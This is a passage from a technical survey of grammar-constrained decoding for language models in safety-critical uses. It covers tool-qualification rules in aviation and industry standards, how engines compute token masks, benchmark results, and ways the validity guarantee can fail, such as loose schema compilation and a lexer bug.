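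The rules in aviation are particularly detailed. FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), which is harmonised with its European counterpart as far as practicable, is based on DO-178C. That standard states when a tool needs qualification, and its companion DO-330 describes how to qualify it. Kornecki (2007), in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, gives the test that the FAA used under the previous version of the standard, DO-178B:

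1. Can the tool insert an error into the airborne software, or miss one that is already there?
2. Will its output go without the verification that the standard prescribes?
3. Does it replace, reduce or automate a process that the standard requires?

If all three answers were yes, the tool needed qualification. DO-178C keeps this basic logic and adds five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. This table from Rapita Systems, a supplier of verification tools, shows how the level depends on what the tool can do wrong and on the level of the software.

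| What the tool could do | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its results also justify reducing other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Qualifying a tool at TQL-1 takes much more work than at TQL-5. A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool 14, according to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the organisations that publish the standards. TQL-5 qualification treats the tool as a black box, so nobody needs to show how its developers built it.

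*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) describes how DO-330 divides the work of qualifying a tool between its user and its developer. The user writes down what the tool has to do in the project. The developer turns this into detailed requirements, a design, code and tests. The user then installs the tool in the environment where it will run and tests whether it meets the project's needs there. At TQL-1, the tests must also exercise the outside components the tool calls, such as file-handling routines. The resulting qualification applies to one specific system, so another project may have to repeat part of the work.

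A language model would have great difficulty reaching TQL-1. Its behaviour comes from training, so a reviewer has no detailed design requirements to trace to individual parts of the model. Even conventional code generators had trouble qualifying under DO-178B. Kornecki reports that suppliers rarely disclosed how their products translated a design into code, and concludes that attempts to qualify a tool without such details would most likely fail. A commercial language model would face the same obstacle if its maker kept its training and internal workings secret.

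DO-178B also allowed only "deterministic" tools to be qualified, meaning tools that produce the same output from the same input in the same environment. A language model that samples its tokens does not meet that definition, and even one run at temperature zero may not. The definition does not require the output to be valid.

### How the burden moves to the checker

According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, DO-178C does not require a generator to be qualified if developers verify its output independently of the tool. Aerospace projects treat compilers this way, since testing the finished program also tests the compiler's output. Kornecki observes that developers had no incentive to qualify a generator when verifying its output took much less effort and led to the same result.

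A program that verifies a generator's output may itself need qualification. Pothon describes an unqualified generator whose output goes to a qualified checker. For level A software, the generator would need TQL-1 without the checker. The checker needs only TQL-5 because it can miss an error but cannot insert one. Developers have used this approach successfully for generators of configuration files and databases, where they can define the full content of the output precisely. Language models write many files of this type.

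Developers get credit only for what the checker verifies. If it verifies a set of coding rules, they still have to verify the program's timing, its memory use and its agreement with the requirements. Likewise, a validator that applies a schema would cover the structure of a configuration file, but its values would have to be checked separately. Using a checker also doesn't let developers reduce software testing, whereas using a qualified generator sometimes does. If they use the checker's results to justify dropping other work, the checker must meet the stricter TQL-4 for software at levels A and B.

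The generator and the checker must also be unlikely to make the same mistake. DO-330 suggests separate development teams or different technical methods. Pothon adds that two tools are not dissimilar if they share code such as libraries, and that sharing a programming language may also be a problem. A constrained decoder and a validator that interpret a schema with the same library would fail this test. CrowdStrike's validator missed the faulty update for a similar reason. These are partly Pothon's own views, since specialists in the forum could not agree on a joint paper about dissimilar tools.

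A constrained decoder helps write the file, so without a later check it would be classed as a tool that can insert errors, which means 76 objectives instead of 14 for level A software. The strictest level would apply to the mask even if developers argued that it limits whatever the model does and is therefore the only part that needs qualification. Under these rules, it is cheaper to use constrained decoding to reduce the number of rejected files and to base the safety case on a separate checker.

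Under ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, developers judge whether a tool could introduce or miss an error and how likely they are to prevent or detect it. If detection is very likely, the tool falls into the lowest of three confidence levels and needs no qualification. IEC 61508, which covers industrial systems, sorts tools into those that cannot affect the final program, those that test or verify it, and those whose output becomes part of the program or its data. A generator in the last group needs evidence that it conforms to its specification or, without that evidence, measures to control the faults it might cause. The forum warns that in IEC 61508, "qualification" instead means the quality a tool must reach before anyone uses it.

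None of these tool rules requires constrained decoding. A project can use a mask, a validator or human review if the evidence covers the errors that matter.

### Standards written for AI

Newer documents deal with AI directly, but they are less specific about tools that write files. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), explains that it is difficult to guarantee the performance of functions based on machine learning. As a technical report, it does not set requirements. The verification problems it lists include the lack of a specification in advance, the limits of test coverage and unpredictable behaviour. Structural validity avoids the first problem because a grammar or schema specifies the valid structure in advance. The report also has a section on supervising an AI system with constraints that keep it within safe limits, an idea related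 to masks and validators.

A more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the second part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system's errors, and the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety functions. That last use would include a language model that writes control programs. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will contain examples. It was a committee draft, which can still change, when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

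In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) apply similar reasoning to language models in safety engineering. They classify uses by how independently the model acts, how much its output matters and how easily people can observe that output, and they compare the precautions with those for older engineering tools. They conclude that language models can bring substantial benefits but are a significant source of risk without safeguards.

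### The case for accepting a high success rate

Critics of requiring certainty can point out that safety standards allow some risk almost everywhere else. They allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. They allow a SIL 4 function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, to fail because of random hardware faults up to once in 10,000 demands. Development assurance does not prove that software is free of faults either. It seems inconsistent to accept these risks but require certainty that an output file will never be missing a bracket.

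Some structural errors are also harmless. Pothon lists tool errors that do not affect safety, including a crash that leaves no output file and a syntax error that makes the compiler reject the code. A tool error is dangerous only if the output is wrong and no later step detects it. This argument is strong for files that developers prepare in advance, but weaker for files that a running system reads, because the system may misread a faulty file without reporting an error, as Cloudflare's older software did.

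Seeking certainty about structure may also misdirect effort. Singh and colleagues found that models make far more mistakes in content than in structure, so a team with a limited budget could probably prevent more harm by improving the values in the output than by removing the last few schema violations.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that numbers help to show that a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle in British safety law, operators must keep reducing a risk until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Ashmore demonstrates that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini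 also consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when the rest of a risk analysis uses them, though they object to claims that nobody can verify.

Operators can also build confidence in stages. When a new aircraft type enters service, it needs evidence only for the first few months and the few aircraft then flying, rather than for its whole service life. If those months pass without a failure, that record supports confidence in the next period, when the fleet is larger. But this reasoning must start from a well-founded belief that the software probably has no serious fault.

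A validator or mask has an advantage over a freely sampling model when a system must handle many files. If an engineer is justifiably 90% sure that a validator is free of faults, there is at least a 90% chance that it will never pass an invalid file, however many files it checks. If a generator has a fixed, nonzero failure rate, its chance of producing no invalid files approaches zero as the number of files grows.

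That confidence has to come from something other than testing. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof can contain mistakes and that it applies to a formal description, which may not match the real system. They thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no examples. Checking a string against a grammar is a good candidate for this kind of assurance, and the machine-checked proof by Bhat and colleagues is a step toward it.

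The critics' argument is therefore stronger for the generator than for the checker. If a reliable checker screens the output and the system can wait in a safe state, a modest test of the generator may be enough. For example, if the generator produces 3,000 test files and all are valid, a plant that needs 10,000 files a year could expect at most about ten rejections a year, as long as its requests resemble those in the test. A hospital that cannot wait for an order would need a lower rejection rate, and so a much longer test.

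## How decoding can be restricted to valid output

Constrained decoding can lower the rejection rate by blocking invalid tokens as the model generates output. The software may have only milliseconds to check which tokens are valid in a vocabulary of 100,000 or more.

### The masked distribution

Bhat and colleagues call the text so far viable if some sequence of further tokens would turn it into a text that the grammar accepts. In a medication order, `{"dose": 5` is viable because the rest of the order can follow, but `{"dose": ]` is not, because nothing written after the bracket can make it valid.

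Let *A*(*w*) be the set of allowed tokens after *w*. A token *v* belongs to this set if *w* followed by *v* is viable. The end symbol belongs to it only if *w* is already a complete, valid text. For every token in the set, constrained decoding replaces the model's probability with:

q(v | w) = Pr(v | w) / Σ Pr(u | w), summing over all u in A(w)

A mask sets the probability of every invalid token to zero. The remaining probabilities are then divided by their total so that they add up to 1 again, which is called renormalising. Suppose a model is writing a sum and has produced `1`. It gives 50% to `)`, 30% to the end symbol and 20% to `+`. No parenthesis is open, so the mask removes `)`. The end symbol rises to 60% and `+` to 40%, which keeps their ratio at three to two.

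A model first produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, and the software then converts the logits to probabilities. In practice, the programs that compute masks, called engines, act on the logits before this conversion. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which sets the logit of each invalid token to minus infinity. The token's probability is then exactly zero at any temperature.

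A mask is sound if every token it allows keeps a valid output reachable, and complete if it allows every such token. Soundness provides the deterministic guarantee. The empty text can be extended to a valid output, and each allowed token preserves this property. The end symbol is allowed only when the text is valid, so any output that reaches it must be valid, as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves. The proof does not show that the model will ever produce the end symbol.

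A complete mask lets the model write any valid file. A mask that forced the model to write the same valid file every time would be sound but useless. An incomplete mask that blocks fewer valid files may still block the only one with the right content.

### From a schema to a parser

The whole procedure has five steps, of which the first happens once per schema and the others repeat for every token:

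1. Compile the schema into a grammar, and split the grammar between a lexer and a parser.
2. Track the state that the lexer and parser have reached after the text so far.
3. Find the tokens that keep a valid ending reachable, and set all others to zero.
4. Renormalise and sample.
5. Pass the new token to the lexer and parser, then return to step 2 unless it was the end symbol.

Moskal, Nori and colleagues, in *LLGuidance*, show how their engine, llguidance, turns a JSON schema into a grammar. Applied to one entry of the medication order from the first section, the same kind of translation would give:

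```
order:     "{" "\"medication\"" ":" STRING ","
               "\"dose\"" ":" NUMBER ","
               "\"frequency\"" ":" FREQUENCY "}"
FREQUENCY: "\"QD\"" | "\"BID\"" | "\"TID\"" | "\"QID\""
```

STRING and NUMBER stand for regular expressions, which are patterns for text without nested structure. For example, `[0-9]+` matches one or more digits.

The lexer groups characters into the grammar's basic symbols, called terminals, such as a number, a string or a bracket. The parser checks whether the terminals come in a legal order. Compiler writers adopted this division in the 1970s because matching patterns takes much less computation than parsing. A lexer normally takes the longest match it can, so after reading `12` it has to read the next character to determine whether the number is finished.

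A lexer can be a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads each character. Its only memory is its current state, which is enough to recognize a number, a date or a record with a fixed list of fields. Nested brackets require more memory, because the machine has to track which ones are open and in what order, and a fixed number of states can do this only up to a limited depth.

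A finite automaton can handle nesting if the depth is limited, but it is often impractical. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove in *DConstrain* that the smallest such automaton needs one state for every possible arrangement of open brackets, plus one for errors. With two kinds of bracket, as in JSON, nesting up to 10 levels takes 2,048 states and nesting up to 20 levels takes about 2.1 million. For 20 levels, a parser with a stack would store at most 20 open brackets.

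Fields that may come in any order cause a similar explosion. An automaton has to track which fields have appeared, so an object with 20 required fields needs at least 2^20 states (about a million). Cao and colleagues show that a context-free grammar for such an object also grows exponentially. A program can avoid this growth by keeping a separate 20-bit checklist while it parses. Fixing the order, as the grammar above does, is simpler but makes the mask incomplete for a schema that allows any order.

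### A worked example

The grammar for sums from the first section allows numbers, plus signs and nested parentheses. Bhat and colleagues pair it with a vocabulary of nine tokens: `1`, `2`, `12`, `+`, `(`, `)`, a space, `1+` and `)+`. The table follows a model as it writes `(1+2)+1`. The table omits the space token, which this grammar allows everywhere.

| Text so far | Open parentheses | Allowed tokens | Sampled token |
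|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | `1` `2` `12` `(` `1+` | `(` |
| `(` | 1 | `1` `2` `12` `(` `1+` | `1+` |
| `(1+` | 1 | `1` `2` `12` `(` `1+` | `2` |
| `(1+2` | 1 | `1` `2` `12` `+` `)` `1+` `)+` | `)+` |
| `(1+2)+` | 0 | `1` `2` `12` `(` `1+` | `1` |
| `(1+2)+1` | 0 | `1` `2` `12` `+` `1+` end | end |

`(1+2` and `(1+2)+1` both end in a number, so the lexer is in the same state after each. Only the stack differs, and it determines whether the model may write `)` or stop.

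The token `)+` covers two terminals, so to test it, the engine has to close the parenthesis, return to the outer expression and check that a plus sign is legal there. The token `1+` is also awkward, because the role of the `1` depends on the text before it. At the start of a sum, the `1` begins a new number, but after `2` it extends that number to 21.

*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) identifies this mismatch between tokens and terminals as the main source of complexity in constrained decoding. Cao and colleagues give the JSON example of the token `}}`. The first brace closes an inner object, and the second is legal only if the outer object already has all its required fields.

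An engine could avoid the problem by blocking every token that spans two terminals, but this would make the mask incomplete and push the model away from familiar ways of dividing text into tokens. Moskal and colleagues note that the vast majority of training text uses one standard division for each string.

### How engines compute masks quickly

The most direct method is to test every token in the vocabulary at every step. According to *GRID* (2026), a paper on generating database queries, a naive version of this parses the whole text so far once per candidate token. Park and colleagues measured how long such testing takes in Outlines, whose grammar module tested each token as the model ran. With simplified grammars for Go, Java and Python and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, finding the valid tokens took around 13 seconds per step. At that rate, a file of 1,000 tokens would take more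 than three and a half hours.

Another option is to sample first and check only the chosen token, sampling again if it is invalid. Moskal and colleagues point out that this can take many attempts in the worst case, and the model cannot start on the next token until one succeeds. By contrast, the engine can compute a full mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, so the constraint adds almost no delay if the mask is ready first. Moskal and colleagues put the time available for computing the mask at between 0.1 and 10 milliseconds, depending on the model, the hardware and the number of simultaneous requests.

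Preparing every mask in advance would be fastest, but the original *XGrammar* (2024) paper explains that the stack has too many possible contents. Engines therefore do only the work that does not depend on the stack in advance. Park and colleagues' engine, GreatGramma, builds a table of the terminals that each token produces from each lexer state. For example, when the lexer is partway through a number, `+` produces "number, plus", and `)` produces "number, closing parenthesis". Many tokens produce the same sequence, so the parser needs to test it only once.

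GreatGramma then sorts the sequences into three groups for each combination of lexer and parser state. If the parser accepts a sequence with an empty stack, as it does with "number, plus", it will accept that sequence with any stack, because the deeper contents don't affect the result. If a sequence fails even when the parser ignores the stack, as two numbers in a row do, no stack can make it legal. Only the remaining sequences, such as "number, closing parenthesis", need a check while the model is running. XGrammar uses a similar division.

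Llguidance prepares much less in advance. It stores the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. Moskal and colleagues illustrate this with 12 tokens and a pattern that allows only digits. Rejecting the letter *a* rules out `a`, `ab`, `an`, `and` and `ant` at once, and rejecting the *e* in `1e` rules out three more. The engine decides all 12 tokens with six tests. The parser takes part in only 0.1% to 1% of token checks, and the lexer handles the rest.

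The tree helps less inside a free-text field, where almost every token is legal and few branches can be skipped. There, llguidance groups tokens that contain only ordinary text and allows a whole group in one step. In tests on about two million masks, this shortcut applied to 54% of them, which took an average of 61 microseconds each. The 0.5% of masks that were almost as permissive but did not qualify took 1,577 microseconds each.

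XGrammar-2 prepares masks when the model first needs them. Li and colleagues designed it for AI agents, which may choose from hundreds of software tools, each with its own schema. When they drew 500 tools at random for each request from a pool of 1,908, no complete grammar recurred, but 95.6% of the parts did. The engine therefore stores masks for parts of a grammar and reuses them across requests. It also replaces long repetitions with a counter, so a text field limited to 10,000 characters doesn't need a separate state for every length.

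These changes shorten preparation but increase the time per token. On a collection of about 11,000 JSON schemas, the engine without them took 4,960 milliseconds to prepare and 46 microseconds per mask. Preparing masks on demand cut preparation time to 612 milliseconds but raised the time per mask to 722 microseconds. With all the changes, the engine took 5 milliseconds to prepare and 126 microseconds per mask.

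| Engine | Tested on | Preparation | Time per mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | Go, Java and Python grammars | 2–5 seconds | 3–15 seconds |
| SynCode | Go, Java and Python grammars | 9–54 minutes | 47–71 milliseconds |
| GreatGramma | Go, Java and Python grammars | 25 seconds–4 minutes | 5–32 milliseconds |
| XGrammar-2 | JSON schemas | 5 milliseconds | 0.13 milliseconds |
| llguidance | JSON schemas | 2 milliseconds | 0.05 milliseconds |

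The first three rows come from one experiment by Park and colleagues. The other two are averages reported by each engine's developers, using grammars much simpler than those for programming languages, so the table does not rank all five engines. The choice of test affects even the comparison between the two fastest. When Li and colleagues ran llguidance on their tool-calling formats, it took about 250 microseconds per token with one format and more than 1,000 with another, and XGrammar-2 was faster.

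Two papers report large speed gains on complex grammars. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) combines the conditions for all tokens into a single test of the stack. This method computed masks up to 700 times faster than earlier methods for programming languages and up to 30 times faster for JSON schemas. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) shrinks the set of tokens the engine has to search, which reduced the total slowdown on the hardest grammars to a factor of 1.2 to 2.

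Constraining output to JSON now slows generation only modestly in a complete system. Li and colleagues found that XGrammar-2 was at most 6% slower than unconstrained generation. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested two models with about 8 billion parameters on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. A JSON constraint slowed output by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, less than the factor of 2 or more that the paper had predicted for larger batches of requests.

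Memory use can also grow as a file gets longer. Llguidance and XGrammar-2 use an Earley parser, which can handle any context-free grammar by keeping a set of possible readings for every position in the text. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an engine that deletes readings that can no longer matter, such as those for a field that is already complete. The engine was up to twice as fast as its competitors.

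A constraint can save time where the format dictates the text. After the opening brace of an order whose first field must be `"medication"`, the text is fixed until the value begins. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures how much choice a format leaves by summing log₂ of the number of allowed tokens at each step, which gives zero for fixed text. An engine can insert fixed text directly and run the model again only at the next choice. Microsoft's *Guidance*, a page about its library for controlling model output, advertises 30% to 50% lower latency and cost, and skipping fixed text could explain part of that saving.

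### Models that fill in many positions at once

The method described so far depends on text that grows from left to right. Diffusion language models instead start with a block of empty positions and fill in several on each pass, in any order. A later word may therefore appear before an earlier one, which leaves gaps in the text the parser has to read.

Two tokens may also be valid separately but not together. Cao and colleagues use a toy grammar that accepts only `aa` and `bb`. Suppose the model gives `a` a 90% probability and `b` a 10% probability in each position. If the software picks the two letters independently, they will differ 18% of the time. Masking each position separately would not help, since both letters are possible in both positions.

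One solution is to let the model propose a token and then check whether the remaining gaps can still be filled. The check has to account for the size of each gap. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a C program that begins `for (`, followed by one empty position and a proposed `)`. A `for` statement needs two semicolons inside the parentheses, which normally take two tokens. An earlier method assumed the gap could be any length, so it accepted the parenthesis even though the program could then no longer be completed validly.

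Zhang and colleagues instead fill the gaps with samples from the model and use an ordinary parser to check whether any result can continue to a valid text. In a test where a valid filling always existed, 10 samples were enough to find one in 98.1% of cases for one model and 97.3% for another. In the remaining cases, the method would reject a good token, so the check is sound but not complete. If the model gets stuck, a recovery step changes the surrounding text.

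DConstrain chooses all the tokens in a block together. For each position, it works out which parser states the model could reach and which tokens lead from one state to the next. This gives a graph in which every path is a valid sequence, and DConstrain either picks the most probable path or samples one. In the toy example, the only paths are `aa`, with a weight of 0.81, and `bb`, with a weight of 0.01, so sampling gives `aa` 98.8% of the time.

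This takes more work than computing a mask because the engine must determine both whether each token is legal and where it leads from many possible states. DConstrain leaves the stack and the checklist of completed fields out of its precomputed tables and fills them in as the model runs. Earlier tools of this kind built both into a finite automaton, so they had to fix the order of fields to keep the automaton small.

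Cao and colleagues tested the alternatives on 2,495 function-calling tasks, with fields allowed in any order. They themselves optimised the two competing methods. The percentages show how many of all the tasks ended with a valid output. The speeds are in tokens per second and cover only the tasks each method completed.

| Method | DiffusionGemma: valid | Speed | LLaDA2.2: valid | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
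| No constraint | 90.3% | 168 | 95.0% | 736 |
| Propose and check (Zhang and colleagues) | 96.5% | 10 | 97.0% | 314 |
| Finite automaton (DINGO) | 85.8% | 3 | 71.3% | 42 |
| DConstrain | 100% | 104 | 100% | 387 |

Almost all the shortfall for the two competing methods came from tasks on which they produced no output, and nearly all the outputs they completed were valid. DINGO could not build its automaton for many schemas within the time and memory limits.

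DConstrain cut DiffusionGemma's speed by 38% and LLaDA2.2's by 47%, far more than a good engine slows an ordinary model. Zhang and colleagues had reported almost no slowdown for their method, but here it made DiffusionGemma about 18 times slower. One likely reason is that DiffusionGemma works on blocks of 256 tokens and LLaDA2.2 on blocks of 32. Tokens conflict more often when a model proposes more of them at once.

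The same tests show why completeness matters. When Cao and colleagues fixed the order of fields, every output from DConstrain was still valid, but the share of correct function calls from DiffusionGemma fell from 81.6% to 37.3%.

### Access to the model

Constrained decoding requires access to the step between the model's scores and the choice of a token, and to the exact text of every token in the vocabulary. Anyone who runs an open model has this access. Red Hat (2025) describes how vLLM applies masks as part of its normal operation, with XGrammar or llguidance as the engine. Llguidance also accepts grammars for formats other than JSON, which would suit a factory with its own control language.

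Customers of a hosted model usually cannot change how it samples, so the provider has to apply the mask. OpenAI began offering this in August 2024 and had switched to llguidance by May 2025, according to Moskal and colleagues. In its *Structured Outputs* guide, OpenAI promises that responses will always follow the customer's JSON Schema, whereas the older "JSON mode" ensures only that the text parses. The model can still refuse a request for safety reasons, and the customer's software can detect such refusals.

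Anthropic offers the same kind of constraint for Claude's answers and for the inputs Claude sends to software tools. On its *Structured outputs* page, Anthropic promises valid JSON with the required fields and correct types, but the service supports only part of the JSON Schema language. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes both features for customers who use Claude through Google.

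The first request with a new schema may take longer. When OpenAI launched its service, Ted Sanders of OpenAI explained, in a comment quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that the company first had to turn each schema into a context-free grammar. Providers store the result for later requests, which can create a privacy problem. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* page says the company keeps compiled schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use, without the protection it gives health information in prompts and responses. A hospital can therefore put a general list of drug codes in a schema, but not a list of one patient's medications.

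## Where the decode-time guarantee can fail

The proof that a sound mask produces only valid files takes the grammar as given and covers only output that reaches the end symbol. In deployment, software has to turn a schema into that grammar, compute a correct mask for every token, and apply those masks on a busy server until the file is complete. A fault at any stage can result in an invalid file, and several known faults produce no error message.

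### From schema to grammar

If the grammar is looser than the schema, even a perfect mask will allow invalid files. This is likely with JSON Schema keywords that are hard to express in a grammar, such as `oneOf`, which requires a value to fit exactly one of several descriptions, and `allOf`, which requires it to fit all of them. For `oneOf`, a grammar can easily accept values that fit at least one description, but to exclude values that fit more than one, the engine has to compare the descriptions with each other.

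An engine that cannot handle a keyword can reject the schema or drop part of the rule and continue. Cao and colleagues documented both. Their own compiler, DConstrain, rejected 1,072 of the 5,754 schemas in a public collection, including 305 with `oneOf` or `allOf` rules that it could not resolve. In October 2026, they reported that XGrammar 0.2.8 compiled 298 of those 305. They searched for texts that a compiled grammar accepted but the original schema forbade, and found at least one for 124 schemas. A separate validator rejected all 124 texts, and a second validator rejected 104. An older version, XGrammar 0.1.27, accepted 123 of the 124 texts.

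One of the schemas comes down to this rule:

```json
{"oneOf": [
  {"type": "integer"}, {"type": "string"}, {"type": "number"},
  {"type": "boolean"}, {"type": "null"}
]}
```

XGrammar accepts `0` for a schema that lists integer and number as options and requires a value to match exactly one option. Zero matches both, so it should be rejected. The rule is probably a mistake, since it forbids every whole number, and the program that reads the output might handle a zero without trouble. XGrammar's error is harder to excuse in another counterexample, where it accepts a bare `0` even though the schema explicitly requires an object.

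XGrammar got 124 of the 298 schemas wrong (42%), but this rate does not apply to schemas in general. Cao and colleagues selected schemas that one compiler had already failed on, all of them with difficult combinations of rules. The true share within that group may be higher, because the search was limited and could have missed counterexamples. The 124 schemas make up 2.2% of the whole collection, which is a minimum because the audit left out the rest. The researchers tested the grammars without running a language model, so their figures do not show how often a model would write one of the counterexamples. For example, a model told to produce a medication order is unlikely to answer with only a zero.

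A broader comparison, *JSONSchemaBench*, shows how differently engines handle rules they cannot enforce. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) assembled 9,558 real schemas and tested six frameworks on most of them. They distinguish three kinds of coverage. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that a framework accepts without an error. Empirical coverage is the share for which its test output was valid. True coverage is the share for which the constraint allows every valid file and no invalid one. Tests cannot establish true coverage because a schema may allow infinitely many files.

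The table shows declared and empirical coverage for a set of simple function calls and a set of hard schemas with 100 to 500 fields each.

| Framework | Simple: accepted | Simple: valid output | Hard: accepted | Hard: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
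| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | under 1% | not reported |

On the hard schemas, XGrammar accepted the most but produced valid output for only about 40% of them. OpenAI accepted very few and produced valid output for all of those. Loose grammars explain only part of XGrammar's shortfall. The test gave each framework 40 seconds to prepare and another 40 to generate output, and Outlines failed mainly because it ran out of time. The open frameworks also ran a very small one-billion-parameter model, while OpenAI and Google used their own models. Accepting fewer schemas did not prevent every failure, since OpenAI's compliance on a set of medium-sized schemas was 92%.

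Geng and colleagues also compared the engines without a language model, using the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs each schema with files marked valid or invalid. An engine is over-constrained if it blocks a valid file and under-constrained if it allows an invalid one. The table shows in how many of the suite's 45 categories each problem occurred at least once.

| Problem | Outlines | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
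|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema did not compile | 42 | 37 | 3 | 25 |
| Engine blocked a valid file | 16 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Engine allowed an invalid file | 8 | 7 | 38 | 1 |

XGrammar compiled nearly everything and allowed invalid files in 38 categories. Several of the researchers who reported this work at Microsoft, which develops Guidance, the framework that did best. But Cao and colleagues, who work elsewhere, found the same kind of fault in XGrammar more than a year later.

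Geng and colleagues accept that a permissive engine can be a reasonable choice if its developers are open about it, because the model may write valid output even when the engine doesn't enforce a rule. The difference is large for a safety case, because a dropped rule turns a deterministic guarantee into a probabilistic one, and a developer who sees the schema compile has no reason to suspect it. Over-constraint is also easier to overlook than a rejected schema, because every file is valid and the only sign of trouble is that a correct value never appears.

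When a tool rejects a schema outright, the developer at least learns of the problem before processing any files. In *STAGE* (2026), a paper on turning documents into JSON, XGrammar compiled 798 of 851 test schemas. The other 53 used keywords it did not support, such as the one that forbids duplicate items in a list. The large providers also reject schemas they cannot enforce. Anthropic returns an error if a schema contains a minimum or maximum for a number, or a length limit for text. Its software libraries can instead rewrite the schema before sending it and check the reply against the limits afterwards, rather than enforcing them through the mask. OpenAI supports numerical limits on most of its models, so a hospital using one of those models could enforce a maximum dose through the mask.

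### Errors in the mask algorithm

Even with a correct grammar, the guarantee can fail if the engine computes the wrong mask. The shortcuts that make engines fast also make them hard to implement correctly. According to Bhat and colleagues, Park and colleagues found that some published decoders blocked legal tokens and others never finished preparing some simple grammars. XGrammar failed to compile one of the test grammars and looped or crashed on others.

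In November 2026, Bhat and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that the mask in GreatGramma, Park and colleagues' engine, is sound and complete. They wrote it in Lean 4, a language for such proofs, in a project of about 9,400 lines. While trying to prove the published lexer correct, they found an error in it.

Their example is an item with the pattern `(ab)*a`, which means any number of `ab` pairs followed by a final `a`. The texts `a`, `aba` and `ababa` are complete items, while `ab` still needs another `a`. An automaton for this pattern has two states:

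- It starts in q₀. Reading `a` takes it to q₁, where the item is complete.
- In q₁, reading `b` takes it back to q₀, because another `a` has to follow.

The lexer also has to accept the end symbol before the model has written anything, in case the grammar allows an empty output. The published design did this by accepting the end symbol whenever the automaton was in q₀. But the automaton is in q₀ at the start and after every `b`, so the lexer could not distinguish an empty output from an unfinished item.

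| Text so far | State | Is the item complete? | End symbol in the published lexer | End symbol in the corrected lexer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | q₀ | No item yet | Accepted | Accepted |
| `a` | q₁ | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |
| `ab` | q₀ | No | Accepted | Blocked |
| `aba` | q₁ | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |

The corrected lexer has an extra start state that it leaves at the first character and does not re-enter while reading text.

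This small fault undermines the guarantee, which depends on the model being able to stop only when the text is complete. Ordinary testing could easily miss it. Tests with JSON should all pass, because a partly written JSON string or number never returns the lexer to its starting state. The fault would appear only in a format with a repeating pattern like this one, perhaps a factory's own control language.

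The corrected proof holds under four assumptions:

- No item in the grammar consists of empty text.
- Every character is also a token on its own, and no token is empty.
- The lexer and parser have no dead states, from which no valid text could follow.
- Some whitespace character always ends the item before it, never forms part of another item, and makes no difference to the parser.

GreatGramma's guarantee depends largely on the assumption that whitespace can always separate one item from the next. To decide whether a token is legal, GreatGramma checks the items that the token completes and the one that comes next. Under this assumption, it does not need to check later items. Suppose a programming language has the keyword `if`, and the parser expects a name such as `x` after it. Without a space, the lexer would read `ifx` as a single name. If the format did not allow a space there, GreatGramma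 could accept a token based on a continuation that the model cannot write.

JSON satisfies the assumption with the newline character, which cannot appear unescaped inside a JSON string. A space would not work, because JSON strings can contain spaces. Python and YAML may not satisfy the assumption, because their parsers cannot ignore indentation. An engine may still compute correct masks for these formats, but this proof is no evidence that it does.

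The theorem applies to a new format only after someone proves that the format meets its assumptions. Bhat and colleagues did this for a simplified version of JSON with limited nesting. The theorem also starts from a finished lexer and parser, so it does not cover the translation from a schema, which is the step XGrammar got wrong. The proved program is not ready for production either, because it was designed for a clear proof rather than speed, and one of its searches can take exponential time. A faster engine would be different code, so its developers would need separate evidence that it gives the same answers.

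The proved checker accepts or rejects each token. The proof does not cover the other software, which must set the probability of the blocked tokens to zero, choose among the rest and report how the response ended.

### Files that never finish

A sound mask always leaves a valid way to finish the output, but the model may reach its token limit first. If a medication order needs at least 15 more tokens and only 10 remain, it can no longer be completed within the limit. An ordinary mask doesn't track the limit, so it keeps allowing tokens until the output stops in the middle of a field.

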